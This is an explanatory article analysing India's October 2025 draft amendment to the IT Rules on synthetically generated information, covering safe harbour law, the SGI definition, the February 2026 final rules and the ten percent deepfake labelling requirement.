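# India's October 2025 draft IT Rules amendment on synthetically generated information

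## Indian platform law and the origins of the draft

On 22 October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published for comment a draft amendment to the country's rules for online platforms. It targeted deepfakes, which are video, images or audio that software has fabricated or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they never did. The draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), created a legal category, "synthetically generated information" (SGI), for content that a computer has made or altered and that reasonably appears authentic. Tools that produce such content would have had to add a label covering at least a tenth of the picture, or the first tenth of an audio clip. Large social media platforms would have had to ask users whether an upload was synthetic, check the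 answer and label the upload accordingly. MeitY adopted a revised version with a narrower definition of SGI on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February.

### Safe harbour and its conditions

The draft relied on a law much older than generative AI, the Information Technology Act, 2000, which regulates "intermediaries". Khaitan & Co's *Proposed amendments to the IT Intermediary Rules* (2025) describes these as entities that receive, store or transmit electronic records on behalf of others, or provide services relating to those records. They include phone companies, web hosts, search engines, messaging apps and video sites. Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, meaning they are not liable for information that others put on their services.

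Section 79(2) sets conditions for this protection. The intermediary must either only provide access to a system that others use, or refrain from starting a transmission, choosing its recipients, and selecting or modifying its contents. In either case, it must also observe "due diligence" and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes. Under section 79(3), an intermediary loses the protection if it takes part in the unlawful act, or if it has actual knowledge of unlawful content and fails to remove it quickly. Law School Policy Review (2025) explains that actual knowledge means a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government agency.

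The IT Rules, 2021 set out what "due diligence" requires. Rule 3 applies to every intermediary. It requires reasonable efforts to keep users from posting listed kinds of harmful content, removal on a court order or government notice, and a system for handling complaints. Rule 4 adds duties for large platforms, called "significant social media intermediaries". According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2025), a MeitY notification of 25 February 2021 set the threshold at 50 lakh (five million) registered users in India. Law School Policy Review describes the arrangement as notice-and-takedown, with no expectation that platforms monitor content on their own initiative. This describes section 79(3) fairly but slightly oversimplifies the rules, since rule 4(4) already required large platforms to try to find certain material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, with automated tools. The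 October draft went much further, because its duty to check would have covered every upload.

The draft also protected platforms that removed material, synthetic or not, as part of reasonable efforts or after a complaint. Removing a post is arguably "selecting" content, which a condition in section 79(2) rules out, and the draft provided that these removals would not breach that condition. The proviso covered only removal and disabling of access, so a platform that altered a user's video by labelling it would have had to argue that it was merely performing its due diligence.

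Under rule 7, an intermediary that breaches the IT Rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and is then liable under any other law the content breaks. The breach is not itself a crime. Suppose someone uploads to a video site a fabricated clip of a surgeon taking a bribe, and the surgeon complains. When MeitY wrote the draft, sites had 24 hours to remove an artificially morphed image of the person complaining and 72 hours to resolve other complaints about prohibited content, according to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament.

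If the site takes the clip down after 20 hours and has followed the other rules, the surgeon can still sue the uploader, but a claim against the site should fail on section 79 alone, whether or not the clip was defamatory. If the site leaves the clip up for two weeks, it loses that defence and the chance to end the claim early. The surgeon must still prove that the clip was defamatory and that the site is answerable for publishing it, and the site may use any defence open to other publishers. The legal risk is nonetheless serious, because defamation in India can lead to prosecution as well as damages.

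A large platform that knowingly let through an unlabelled AI-made video of a tiger walking through a shopping centre would also have failed in due diligence under the draft. But nobody would have had a legal claim over the video, so losing protection for it would not have harmed the platform. The threat of losing protection was therefore strongest for content that was already unlawful and weak for the harmless synthetic material that makes up much of what the labels would have covered. Platforms could not rely on this too heavily, however, because Rule 7 refers to the intermediary and not to the single post. A cautious lawyer would worry that one lapse might endanger protection for other content too.

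It is less clear whether the makers of AI tools are intermediaries at all. Safe harbour is reserved for those who do not select or modify what they carry, but an image generator produces the picture itself. Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance & Policy Project, quoted in JurisHour's *MeitY Proposes Mandatory Labelling, Traceability for AI Generated Content* (2025), said that India had implicitly chosen to regulate generative AI platforms as intermediaries, which gave them a plausible claim to safe harbour. Nishith Desai Associates took nearly the opposite view, that generative AI models and platforms did not appear to carry similar obligations. The draft's wording favours Garg's view, since it placed the labelling duty on any intermediary offering a computer resource that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the creation of SGI. But the duty applied only to intermediaries. A company outside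 that definition has no safe harbour to lose, and the draft attached no other penalty.

### From advisories to a draft rule

The government first responded to deepfakes by reminding platforms of existing rules. In early November 2023, a video spread that appeared to show the actress Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift; someone had used AI to put her face on footage of another woman. Within a day or so, MeitY sent an advisory to the large platforms. Daily Excelsior's *Govt issues advisory to social media platforms over deepfakes* reported that MeitY told them to remove deepfakes within 36 hours of a report and warned that they could lose their protection under section 79(1) if they did not comply. MeitY issued a further advisory on 26 December 2023.

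The next one supplied much of the October draft's language. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated 1 March 2024, advised any intermediary whose software could create potential misinformation or deepfakes to label the output or embed in it a "permanent unique metadata or identifier, by whatever name called". The October draft repeats those words exactly. What surrounds them differs in ways that matter:

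- The advisory covered content that "may be used potentially as misinformation or deepfake". The draft replaced this test of possible misuse with a test of appearance, and so reached much more harmless material.
- The advisory contemplated an identifier that could lead back to the user or the first originator of the misinformation. The draft's identifier had only to show that the content was synthetic and that the intermediary's tool had made it.
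- The advisory set no size for a label and did not insist that anyone be able to see it. The ten percent figure was new in October 2025.

The March advisory also told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. MeitY withdrew that requirement two weeks later. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) describes the withdrawal as presumably a response to industry concerns. The replacement advisory of 15 March kept the metadata wording, as Ahlawat & Associates' *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent* notes. According to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024), the ministry sent the replacement to eight large platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and ShareChat.

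IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding in India, even if they reveal the government's thinking. A platform could therefore ignore the labelling advice without breaking any rule. The October draft would have made labelling mandatory. In spring 2026, MeitY proposed a broader change that would make compliance with its advisories part of due diligence, as Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT Rules* (2026) describes.

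In November 2024 the government was still telling Parliament that existing law covered deepfakes. Its written answer in the Rajya Sabha's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024) stated that the Act and its rules define offences without distinguishing AI-generated information from any other kind, and called deepfakes "another form of misinformation". On that view, the October draft changed very little by providing that references to "information" used for an unlawful act include SGI. The labelling duties were the substantive change, because they applied to synthetic content whether or not it was unlawful.

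Pressure for that departure came from the courts and Parliament. *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) concerned two petitions in the Delhi High Court over the lack of deepfake regulation. On 21 November 2024, MeitY told the court that it had formed a committee on deepfakes the day before. The court ordered the committee to study foreign law, including the European Union's, and to hear platforms and victims. ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025) reported that by March 2025 the committee's focus areas included mandatory labelling, though MeitY also told the court that "deepfake" had no fixed definition.

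Two parliamentary committees then pressed for tougher law. The Home Affairs committee reported on cybercrime on 20 August 2025, and Fox Mandal's *Parliamentary Panel's Recommendations on Cybercrime* lists limits on safe harbour among its recommendations. The proposals of the committee on communications and information technology were closer to the eventual draft. Telangana Today's *Parliament panel urges legal framework to curb AI-generated fake news* (2025) reported in mid-September that this committee's draft report proposed mandatory labels on AI-generated content and licences for the people who make it. The committee presented the final version, *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News* (2025), to the Speaker on 4 October, less than three weeks before MeitY published its draft amendment, which included labelling but not licensing. The report is unlikely to have prompted the draft by itself,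 because the interval was so short and the label wording was already 19 months old.

Meanwhile, deepfakes had spread beyond putting film stars' faces on other people's bodies. Outlook Business' *Govt Tightens Grip on Deepfakes, Drafts Rules for AI Transparency* described scams in 2025 that used the likenesses of the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the Infosys co-founder Narayana Murthy. The Delhi High Court acted against videos in which the cardiologist Naresh Trehan seemed to give medical advice, a case that Mondaq's *The rising tide of deepfakes in India* discusses alongside earlier suits by celebrities. The court also ordered Google to remove advertisements showing a fake arrest of the spiritual leader Sadhguru. In the weeks before the draft, the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan sued Google and YouTube for 4 crore (40 million) rupees over alleged deepfakes,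 according to ThePrint's *Govt proposes tighter rules for AI-content, deepfakes* (2025).

### MeitY's stated reasons

In an explanatory note issued with the draft, MeitY argued that generative AI can produce "convincing falsehoods" and that people were using them to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit fraud. It also cited non-consensual intimate imagery. According to Obhan (2025), in *Drafting Deepfake Defences*, the ministry said that members of both houses of Parliament had raised concerns, that advisories had followed, and that the amendment would supply a clear legal basis for labelling and accountability. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a simpler reason, that users should know whether what they see is synthetic or real.

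Some of these reasons support labelling better than others. A label helps a viewer who might otherwise believe a forged speech or a fake investment tip. It does much less for a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, because the video harms her even if viewers know it is fake. The removal deadlines already in the rules are more useful to her.

The note and the draft also differed on scope. JurisHour reported that, according to MeitY, the duties would apply only to publicly available or published content. Law School Policy Review found no such limit in the draft's text and warned that the duties could extend to private or encrypted messages. The objection is sound as a matter of drafting, because platforms have to comply with the rule itself, even if a court may consult the explanatory note.

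### The separate amendment on takedown orders

At the same time, MeitY announced a second change to the IT Rules, which is easy to confuse with the draft because both are titled "Amendment Rules, 2025". The second change was final and took effect on 15 November 2025, according to MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025). It rewrote rule 3(1)(d), which requires intermediaries to remove unlawful content on a court order or government notice. S.S. Rana & Co.'s *2025 IT Rules Amendment* (2025) explains that it restricted the power to order removal to senior officials. MeitY presented it as a safeguard that would make removals transparent and proportionate. It applies to all unlawful content and does not require labels.

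Critics object to the larger system those officials work in. Officials send many removal notices through Sahyog, a government portal that Digital Terminal's *India's Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats* describes as an automated, centralised channel to intermediaries. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani challenged the portal and the IT Rules in the Bombay High Court. The court adjourned both petitions on 11 September 2026 without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). Amnesty International (2026) complains that the government keeps proposing amendments while challenges to earlier ones are still before the courts.

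### Chronology

- **22 October 2025:** MeitY releases the draft on synthetic content, with comments due by 6 November.
- **6 November 2025:** The deadline moves to 13 November, as Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules*, reports.
- **15 November 2025:** The separate amendment to rule 3(1)(d) takes effect.
- **10 February 2026:** MeitY notifies the final amendment on synthetic content as G.S.R. 120(E). It also introduces a three-hour deadline for removing flagged unlawful content and shortens the time for handling complaints, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026).
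- **20 February 2026:** The February rules come into force.
- **30 March 2026:** MeitY publishes a further draft amendment to the IT Rules.
- **21 April 2026:** MeitY adds a proposal for continuous labels on synthetic content. It later moves the comment deadline from 29 April to 7 May.
- **December 2026:** The February rules remain the law in force. MeitY does not appear to have finalised the spring proposals.

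## What counts as synthetically generated information

The duties to label and check content in the October draft all depended on the definition of synthetically generated information (SGI). Draft rule 2(1)(wa) defined SGI as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" in such a way that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Content had to meet both requirements, one about how it was made and one about how it looked. Both were easy to meet, so the definition covered far more than deepfakes.

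### The wording of the draft

The draft did not define "artificially" or "algorithmically". "Algorithmically" excludes very little, since camera apps that sharpen pictures and spelling checkers both use algorithms. "Artificially" suggests fakery and might have narrowed the definition on its own, but the draft joined the two words with "or", so meeting either was enough. Neither word requires the use of AI, so a person who slows down a genuine recording in an ordinary video editor to make a politician sound drunk has altered it algorithmically.

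"Created" and "generated" cover new content, while "modified" and "altered" cover changes to something that already exists. The draft set no minimum amount of change, so it covered brightening a photograph as well as inventing one. In *Comments on the Draft amendments*, a submission for the consumer group CUTS International, Banerjee (2025) asked MeitY to add "or any part thereof" so that partly real content would clearly count. The addition seems unnecessary, because inserting one fabricated sentence into a real recording already alters the recording.

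The Act defines "computer resource" to include computers, networks, data and software, so the term covers almost everything online. Even a recording of a person imitating the prime minister has passed through a phone's audio software before anyone uploads it.

That left the test of appearance to narrow the definition. It excluded obvious cartoons and fantasy, but the draft did not require content to be false, intended to deceive, or harmful. Even a faithful photograph would meet the test, because it appears authentic. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, also objected that the test was subjective. This is only partly fair, since courts often ask how something would appear to a reasonable person. The makers of AI tools would have found the test harder to apply, because they would have had to do so before any viewer had seen the output.

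The definition also did not specify a medium. Terms that the IT Rules leave undefined take their meaning from the Act, where "information" includes text, images, sound, voice, software and databases. An AI-written news report that appeared true therefore counted as SGI. MeitY may not have been thinking much about text, because it set the label's measurements for pictures and audio, but Banerjee read the definition as covering text and welcomed its breadth.

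### Deepfakes, AI-generated content and misinformation

The draft's definition of SGI covered more than deepfakes, though the two are often treated as synonyms. A deepfake shows or imitates a person, and the definition did not require a person. A&O Shearman's *Real or fake?* (2024) gives a range of meanings for "synthetic media", and the draft was close to the broad end, which includes any content that someone has digitally created or altered. The narrow end includes only AI-generated content that recreates human subjects.

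AI-generated content and SGI overlap but are not the same. *The Future of Synthetic Media*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, defines synthetic media as video, images, text or audio generated wholly or partly by AI. An AI-made cartoon meets that definition but would not have been SGI under the Indian draft, which covered only content that reasonably appears authentic or true. A photograph convincingly altered by hand in an image editor would have been SGI even though no AI was involved.

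Misinformation conveys something false, whereas synthetically generated information (SGI) can be accurate, as a computer reconstruction of a flood could be. A genuine photograph of an old flood misinforms people if it is reposted as if it were taken yesterday, even though nobody fabricated the image.

### Rule 2(1A) and unlawful content

Draft rule 2(1A) extended the existing rules on unlawful information to SGI, "unless the context otherwise requires". It specifically named rule 3(1)(b) on harmful posts, rule 3(1)(d) on removal orders, rule 4(2) on tracing the first sender of a message, and rule 4(4) on automated searches.

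This added nothing logically, because the draft defined SGI as a kind of information, so rules about information already applied to it. Rule 3(2)(b) already mentioned artificially morphed images, and rule 4(4) already covered simulated depictions of rape and child sexual abuse. DSCI warned of redundancy, and Banerjee, who supported the provision, agreed that it created no new category of illegality. The main practical benefit was that platforms could no longer argue that a fabricated video was outside the rules, though that argument would probably have failed before.

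WITNESS (2025), an international human rights organisation that works on video evidence, asked MeitY to delete the provision as "unnecessary and risky". Its argument that the provision was unnecessary is persuasive. The risk is harder to see in the text, because the provision covered only information used to commit an unlawful act. WITNESS's worry is more plausible if it meant that nervous platforms would also remove lawful AI-assisted posts.

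Banerjee suggested limiting enforcement to synthetic content that was demonstrably harmful or unlawful and whose maker apparently intended to deceive or cause harm. That would have protected satire, but it would also have protected fabricated material more than genuine material. Someone who circulated a fake nude of a colleague "as a joke" could have denied intending to deceive or harm anyone, an excuse unavailable for a real photograph.

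### The overbreadth objection

Industry bodies and civil society groups made much the same argument against the definition, starting from the point that software alters almost everything people post. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* notes that many smartphone cameras have AI editing built in, and that most people would not call a cropped or colour-corrected picture "digitally altered". The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which represents online companies, told MeitY that the definition would cover "routine, good-faith" editing of images, video and text, according to Business Standard's *AI content norms unimplementable*. *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, from the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, adds the rewriting and summarising of text. The draft's wording supports them, since it contained no exception for any of these uses.

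Most of this altered content also appears authentic, usually because it is genuine. The test of whether content appears authentic, which MeitY presumably meant to catch convincing fakes, therefore covered genuine material too. MeitY could have replied that a court would read the definition in light of its purpose, which was to deal with deepfakes. But platforms would have had to comply long before any court did so, and their lawyers would have started from the definition's wording.

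The definition's breadth mattered because the draft required a visible label on synthetically generated information regardless of risk. The Data Security Council of India complained that the definition treated routine text refinement the same as a fabricated video of a public figure.

The remaining premise is that labelling so much would do damage. WITNESS expected it to stigmatise legitimate work, especially by independent journalists and small organisations that use AI for captions and translation. SFLC.in expected platforms to censor too much because they could not tell what the definition covered. These are forecasts, but they are plausible because a platform risked losing its safe harbour if it labelled too little, and risked only annoying its users if it labelled too much. If most photographs carried a label, viewers would also learn very little from it about any one of them.

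The critics differed more over the remedy:

- **WITNESS** proposed covering content only where automated processes "materially influence the content's form or meaning" and where the result is meant to mislead users about its origin or authenticity, or is reasonably likely to do so. It exempted accessibility tools, restoration, translation and captioning unless they changed the meaning or were likely to deceive. It also exempted artistic, satirical, journalistic, educational and research uses that make their context clear.
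- **CUTS International** wanted to replace "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" with "intended to appear authentic or true".
- **DSCI** proposed tiers of risk in place of new wording. Realistic impersonation and financial fraud would carry the heaviest duties, while satire that people might mistake for fact would get a contextual label.
- **SFLC.in** held up the Election Commission's advisory of 24 October 2025 as a better model. It bars campaigns from using unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent.
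- **The Internet Freedom Foundation**, another Indian digital rights group, asked MeitY to withdraw the draft altogether, as WITNESS reported.

A test based only on intent would have worked badly for labels that a tool adds when it creates content. An image generator cannot determine whether its user wants a picture of a flooded airport for a joke or a fraud, and other people may repost the joke as news. WITNESS's alternative test, whether content is "reasonably likely" to mislead, does not depend on the user's intent, but someone must still guess how viewers will react.

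### The case for a broad definition

This difficulty is also the best argument for MeitY's approach. If nobody can tell when a fake is made whether it will cause harm, a labelling rule has to cover harmless fakes too. The harms also vary. Khaitan & Co describe Indian cases involving celebrities' personality rights, social media fraud and manipulation of securities markets. A definition that listed particular harms would probably have missed some of these, and one limited to AI would not have covered the slowed-down recording of the politician.

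A label is also a milder measure than removal. MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, argued that it gives people "the opportunity to examine" content knowing that it is AI-generated, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. This is a good reason to label a realistic AI video, but not a colour-corrected photograph, which no one needs to examine more carefully because software adjusted the colours. The arguments for a broad definition support leaving out any requirement of AI use, intent or harm, but they do not explain why the draft had no exception for ordinary editing.

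### The definition in the February rules

MeitY accepted much of the criticism. The February rules kept the four verbs and the reference to a computer resource but restricted SGI to "audio, visual or audio-visual information". According to LawWeb's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026), this category includes photographs, graphics, videos and sound recordings. The content must appear "real, authentic or true". It must also depict a person or event, and the depiction must be "indistinguishable" from a natural person or a real event, or "likely to be perceived" that way.

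The person shown need not exist, because an invented face can look like a natural person. But the content must show a person or an event, so a realistic picture of a hotel room that was never built would probably fall outside the definition, even if it could be used for fraud. The new wording also drops "reasonably" and does not specify whose perception counts. Nishith Desai Associates warn that people may disagree about what is indistinguishable from reality.

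Three exclusions follow, which Kothari (2026), in *India's New Frontier In Digital Content And AI Regulation*, sets out with examples:

- **Editing:** routine or good-faith editing, for example adjusting colours, reducing noise or compressing a file, provided that it does not materially change or misrepresent what the original contains, its context or its meaning.
- **Documents:** routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, educational materials and research outputs, including hypothetical or illustrative content, so long as it does not result in a false document or false electronic record.
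- **Accessibility and similar uses:** use of a computer solely to improve matters such as accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, without generating or manipulating any "material part" of the original. Subtitles and audio descriptions are examples.

For genuine footage, the exclusions matter more than the new definition. An edited interview shows a real person, so it still meets the definition's test of depicting someone in a way that is indistinguishable from a natural person. Only the editing exclusion can take it out of the rules, and that exclusion depends on whether the change was "material".

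Nishith Desai Associates report that MeitY's FAQs treat forged certificates and identity papers as unlawful SGI. But a forged degree certificate with no photograph does not portray a person or, on an ordinary reading, an event, as the main definition requires. Failing to qualify for the exclusion for documents does not bring it within that definition. Forgery is illegal anyway, but a platform could reasonably doubt whether its SGI duties apply to such a certificate.

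MeitY published the FAQs on 11 February 2026, a day after notifying the rules, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026). Under the FAQs, text-only AI output is not SGI. Mondaq's *Decoding the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* adds that intermediaries' general duties on unlawful information still apply to such text. Without the clarification, someone might have argued that the February rules left AI-written text out of "information", because they retained rule 2(1A), which expressly includes synthetic audio and video. Kothari reads rule 2(1A) as also covering unlawful synthetic video with a written caption. The FAQs are guidance, however, and MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a condensed version of them, carries a warning that they do not amend the rules.

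### Eight cases under both definitions

The table applies the text of each definition to eight cases. "Unclear" means that the wording reasonably supports either answer.

| Case | October draft | February rules |
|---|---|---|
| Phone photo with automatic retouching | SGI: software altered it and it looks authentic | Not SGI, unless the retouching materially changes what the photo shows |
| Colour-corrected interview | SGI, for the same reason | Not SGI: the editing exclusion names colour adjustment |
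| Speech dubbed into another language with an AI copy of the speaker's voice | SGI | **Unclear**, probably SGI: translation is excluded, but the new voice may be a "material part" |
| Cartoon | Probably not SGI: it does not look authentic | Not SGI: nobody would mistake it for a real person or event |
| Realistic explosion in a feature film | **Unclear**: it looks real, but viewers know it is fiction | **Unclear**, for the same reason; no exclusion covers films |
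| Satirical voice clone of a politician | **Unclear**: the voice seems authentic, the words may not | **Unclear**: the same problem, with no exclusion for satire |
| AI-written news text | SGI if it reads as authentic or true | Not SGI, though duties on unlawful text still apply |
| Realistic invented flood scene with no people | SGI | SGI: a flood is an event, and no person need appear |

The February rules settle the everyday cases well. Phone photos are the least clear of these, because some cameras now do more than adjust light and colour. If a phone replaces a person's closed eyes with open ones from another frame, most people would call the result a better photograph of the same moment. If it adds a missing relative to a wedding picture, the change is surely material. Many edits will fall between these two.

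Dubbing is hard to classify because it can both translate speech and fabricate it. Subtitles leave the original speech intact, but a cloned voice makes the speaker appear to say sentences in a language they may not know, even if the translation is accurate. The accessibility exclusion seems to protect the purpose of dubbing but not the use of a cloned voice to do it.

Whether a film's visual effects count as SGI depends on what "perceived" refers to. A cinema audience knows that an explosion is an effect, but a ten-second clip of it on social media may look like news footage. If "perceived" refers to the whole work as people normally see it, the film is outside the definition and the clip may be inside. If it refers only to the images, both are inside. The first reading is more sensible, though it means that the same footage can become SGI when someone takes it out of the film.

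Satire is the hardest case, because a good voice clone sounds exactly like its target even when the words make clear that it is a joke. If only the voice must be indistinguishable from a real person's, nearly every competent clone is SGI, and MeitY's FAQs do list voice cloning as an example. If the whole performance must be believable, a clip of a minister promising free elephants to every household is not SGI. Nishith Desai Associates think clear parodies may fall outside the definition but regard satire as a grey area. MeitY did not adopt WITNESS's exemption for satire that makes its context clear.

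Whether a clip counts as SGI matters more under the February rules than it did under the draft. A clip that is not SGI needs no label, and SGI that is not deceptive needs only a label, but platforms must also prevent SGI that falsely depicts a person in a manner "likely to deceive". A platform could therefore block a satirist's clip if the joke is too subtle. Labelling the clip as synthetic would weaken the case for blocking it, since a listener who knows the voice is artificial is harder to deceive, but the label may also spoil the joke.

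## The ten percent label and embedded metadata

Draft rule 3(3) required certain tools to mark the SGI that people made with them. In the wording that MeitY published, the duty had these parts:

1. The rule applied to any intermediary offering a computer resource that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or altering of information as SGI.
2. All such SGI had to carry either a prominent label or "a permanent unique metadata or identifier". Metadata here means machine-readable data stored in the file.
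3. The label, metadata or identifier had to be prominently visible or audible "on or within" the content.
4. In visual content it had to cover at least ten percent of the surface area. In audio it had to come "during the initial ten percent" of the running time.
5. It had to let people identify the content immediately as synthetic and as the product of that intermediary's tool. A notice reading only "AI-generated" might have fallen short, because it does not identify the tool.
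6. The intermediary could not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove it.

### Which tools the rule covered

MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, expected the rule to bind AI developers, including the providers of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. But the rule bound only intermediaries, and the Act defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company's status can vary from one record to the next. An AI company that stores a user's finished picture is handling a record for someone else. When it generates the picture, it is arguably producing a record of its own. The company could respond that it made the picture at the user's request, as a service to the user.

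The draft's wording gave MeitY a better argument against AI companies that also run platforms. Google is clearly an intermediary when it runs YouTube, and Gemini is a computer resource that it offers. A company that offered only a chatbot would have had a stronger objection. Developers who publish models for people to run on their own computers would have been the hardest to bring under the rules, since they never handle their users' files.

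The government has not settled the question since. In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether generative AI services are intermediaries, and whether guidelines would separate systems that generate content from those that only give access to other people's content. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that the junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions performed. This is a fair reading of the Act, but a company cannot tell from it whether it has to add labels.

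Photo editors and camera apps can alter pictures, and the draft's phrase "may enable" did not require their makers to intend that anyone produce fakes. An online editor that stores its customers' photographs would probably have been covered. The maker of a program installed on a laptop, or of a camera app that saves pictures only to the phone, could have argued that it handles no records for anyone. The duty would then have depended on where the software kept its files, which has little to do with how well it can fake a photograph.

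The draft's broad definition of SGI made the labelling duty unreasonable for the editing tools it covered. Someone who brightened a holiday photo would have received it with a label covering a tenth of the image. Krishnan said in December 2025 that the industry mainly wanted a clear distinction between material changes and routine enhancement, according to Business Standard. The February rules made that distinction by excluding routine editing from SGI.

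### The separate platform label

Press accounts often confused the tool's label with a separate one that large platforms would have had to add. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, described the ten percent minimum as a requirement for platforms' labels, but the draft applied it only to the tool's label, under rule 3(3). Rule 4(1A) required large platforms to put "an appropriate label or notice" on synthetic uploads, clearly and prominently, but set no size.

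If someone made a fake news clip with an AI video app and posted it on a large platform, the app would have had to cover a tenth of the frame with a label, while the platform could have met its own labelling duty with a line of text beneath the clip. Nishith Desai Associates (2025) read rule 3(3) as covering only SGI made with the intermediary's own tool, so a company that only hosted the clip had no duty under that rule. A platform with a built-in AI video filter would have had both duties for clips made with the filter.

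### Ambiguities in the wording

The draft required metadata, like labels, to be visible or audible, so the phrase "labelled or embedded" did not give companies the choice it seemed to offer between a visible label and hidden metadata. Nobody can see metadata unless software displays it, so a company that chose metadata would have had to print it on the picture, making it a label.

The "or" also let a tool comply by putting a large enough label on its pictures without embedding anything in the file, which MeitY presumably did not want. The wording is probably muddled because MeitY took the choice between labels and metadata from its March 2024 advisory and then added a visibility requirement that makes sense only for labels.

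For video, the draft specified how much of the picture the label had to cover but not how long it had to stay on screen. A label shown for a single frame would hardly be "prominent", but one shown for the first five seconds might be. The draft also did not address videos that combine real footage with a cloned voice. Such a video would have needed an audible notice if its soundtrack counted as "audio content". Otherwise, the only warning about the voice would have been a large label over the real footage.

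A disclosure "during the initial ten percent" of an audio clip could mean one that lasts throughout that period or one that occurs at some point in it. Nishith Desai Associates took the stricter view, under which a ten-minute clip needs a full minute of disclosure. That reading matches the rule for pictures, where the label had to fill a full tenth of the image. The looser reading is more natural English and far more practical, since one sentence near the start is enough to inform listeners.

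### What ten percent amounts to

A high-definition picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, so a ten percent label had to cover at least 207,360 of them. That is a full-width strip 108 pixels high, or a square with sides of about 455 pixels, more than two-fifths of the picture's height. The table gives the minimum for this and other cases.

| Content | Ten percent |
|---|---|
| Picture, 1920 by 1080 pixels | 207,360 pixels: a strip 108 pixels high |
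| Profile picture, 400 by 400 pixels | 16,000 pixels: a strip 40 pixels high, or a square of about 126 pixels a side |
| Voice message, 5 seconds | Half a second |
| Audio clip, 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Podcast, 1 hour | 6 minutes |

A percentage works better for pictures than for sound. A label that covers a tenth of a picture still does so when the picture shrinks to fit a phone, but a spoken notice takes the same time however short the recording is. A two-second notice fits into the first tenth of a clip only if the clip lasts at least 20 seconds. The rule therefore left too little time for a notice in short voice messages, which are well suited to impersonating a relative who needs money. On the stricter reading, it also required six minutes of warnings in an hour-long podcast.

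The ten percent requirement was inexact even for pictures, because the draft did not define "covering". A company could have argued that a faint watermark spread across the whole image covered all of it. The draft also required the label to be prominent, which would have ruled out the faintest watermarks, but prominence is a matter of judgement, which a fixed number is meant to avoid.

The draft also posed a difficulty for pictures edited in several tools. If someone generated an image in one app and altered it in two more, each app would have had to add a mark identifying itself. Unless the apps could share a label, the three marks would have taken up 30 percent of the picture.

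### The ban on enabling removal

Clause (b) prohibited the intermediary from enabling "the modification, suppression or removal" of the label or identifier. A generator could not have offered unlabelled downloads to paying customers, for example. Cropping is a harder case because an app that puts a strip along the bottom of a picture and also has a crop tool enables users to remove the strip. Such an app would have had to restrict cropping or add the label again afterwards.

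The ban applied only to intermediaries that offered such tools. A user who saved the picture and cropped it in an offline editor would not have broken rule 3(3). Krishnan's claim that labels "cannot be deleted" (India TV, 2025) was therefore too strong. He also said that enforcement would apply only to unlawful content. The draft contained no such limit, although losing safe harbour matters mainly for unlawful content. A company that relied on this statement would have had little reason to label harmless pictures.

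### Whether labels would prevent deception

The case for mandatory labels has four premises: that viewers cannot tell synthetic content from real content, that a label changes what they believe, that deceptive content will be labelled, and that people will not assume unlabelled content is real.

The draft nearly guaranteed that viewers could not tell, since it covered only content that reasonably appears authentic.

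A label's effect on beliefs depends on whether people notice it and what they conclude from it. A label covering a tenth of the frame is hard to miss, but it shows only how a clip was made, so viewers might wrongly dismiss an accurate one. Nishith Desai Associates expect people to stop paying attention if labels appear on large amounts of harmless content, which is plausible given how much the draft covered. They also worry that a legal test of appearing "authentic or true" could make labelled content seem verified. This is far-fetched because viewers don't see the legal definition when they see the label.

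Deceptive content is much less likely to carry a label. A fraudster can use a model that runs on a home computer, choose a foreign service that ignores Indian law, or crop the label out of the picture. Labels do more against accidental deception. If a stranger reposts a realistic synthetic joke as news, viewers can still see from the original label that it is synthetic.

Widespread labelling may also make people more trusting of whatever has no label. In an invented example, 1,000 realistic clips include 600 genuine ones, 300 harmless synthetic ones and 100 synthetic ones meant to deceive. If labels reach all the harmless synthetic clips but only 20 of the deceptive ones, 680 clips remain unlabelled, 80 of them deceptive. The chance that an unlabelled clip is synthetic falls from 40 percent to about 12 percent, so viewers have good reason to be less wary. But the chance that it is deceptive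 rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent, because most of the clips that gained labels were harmless.

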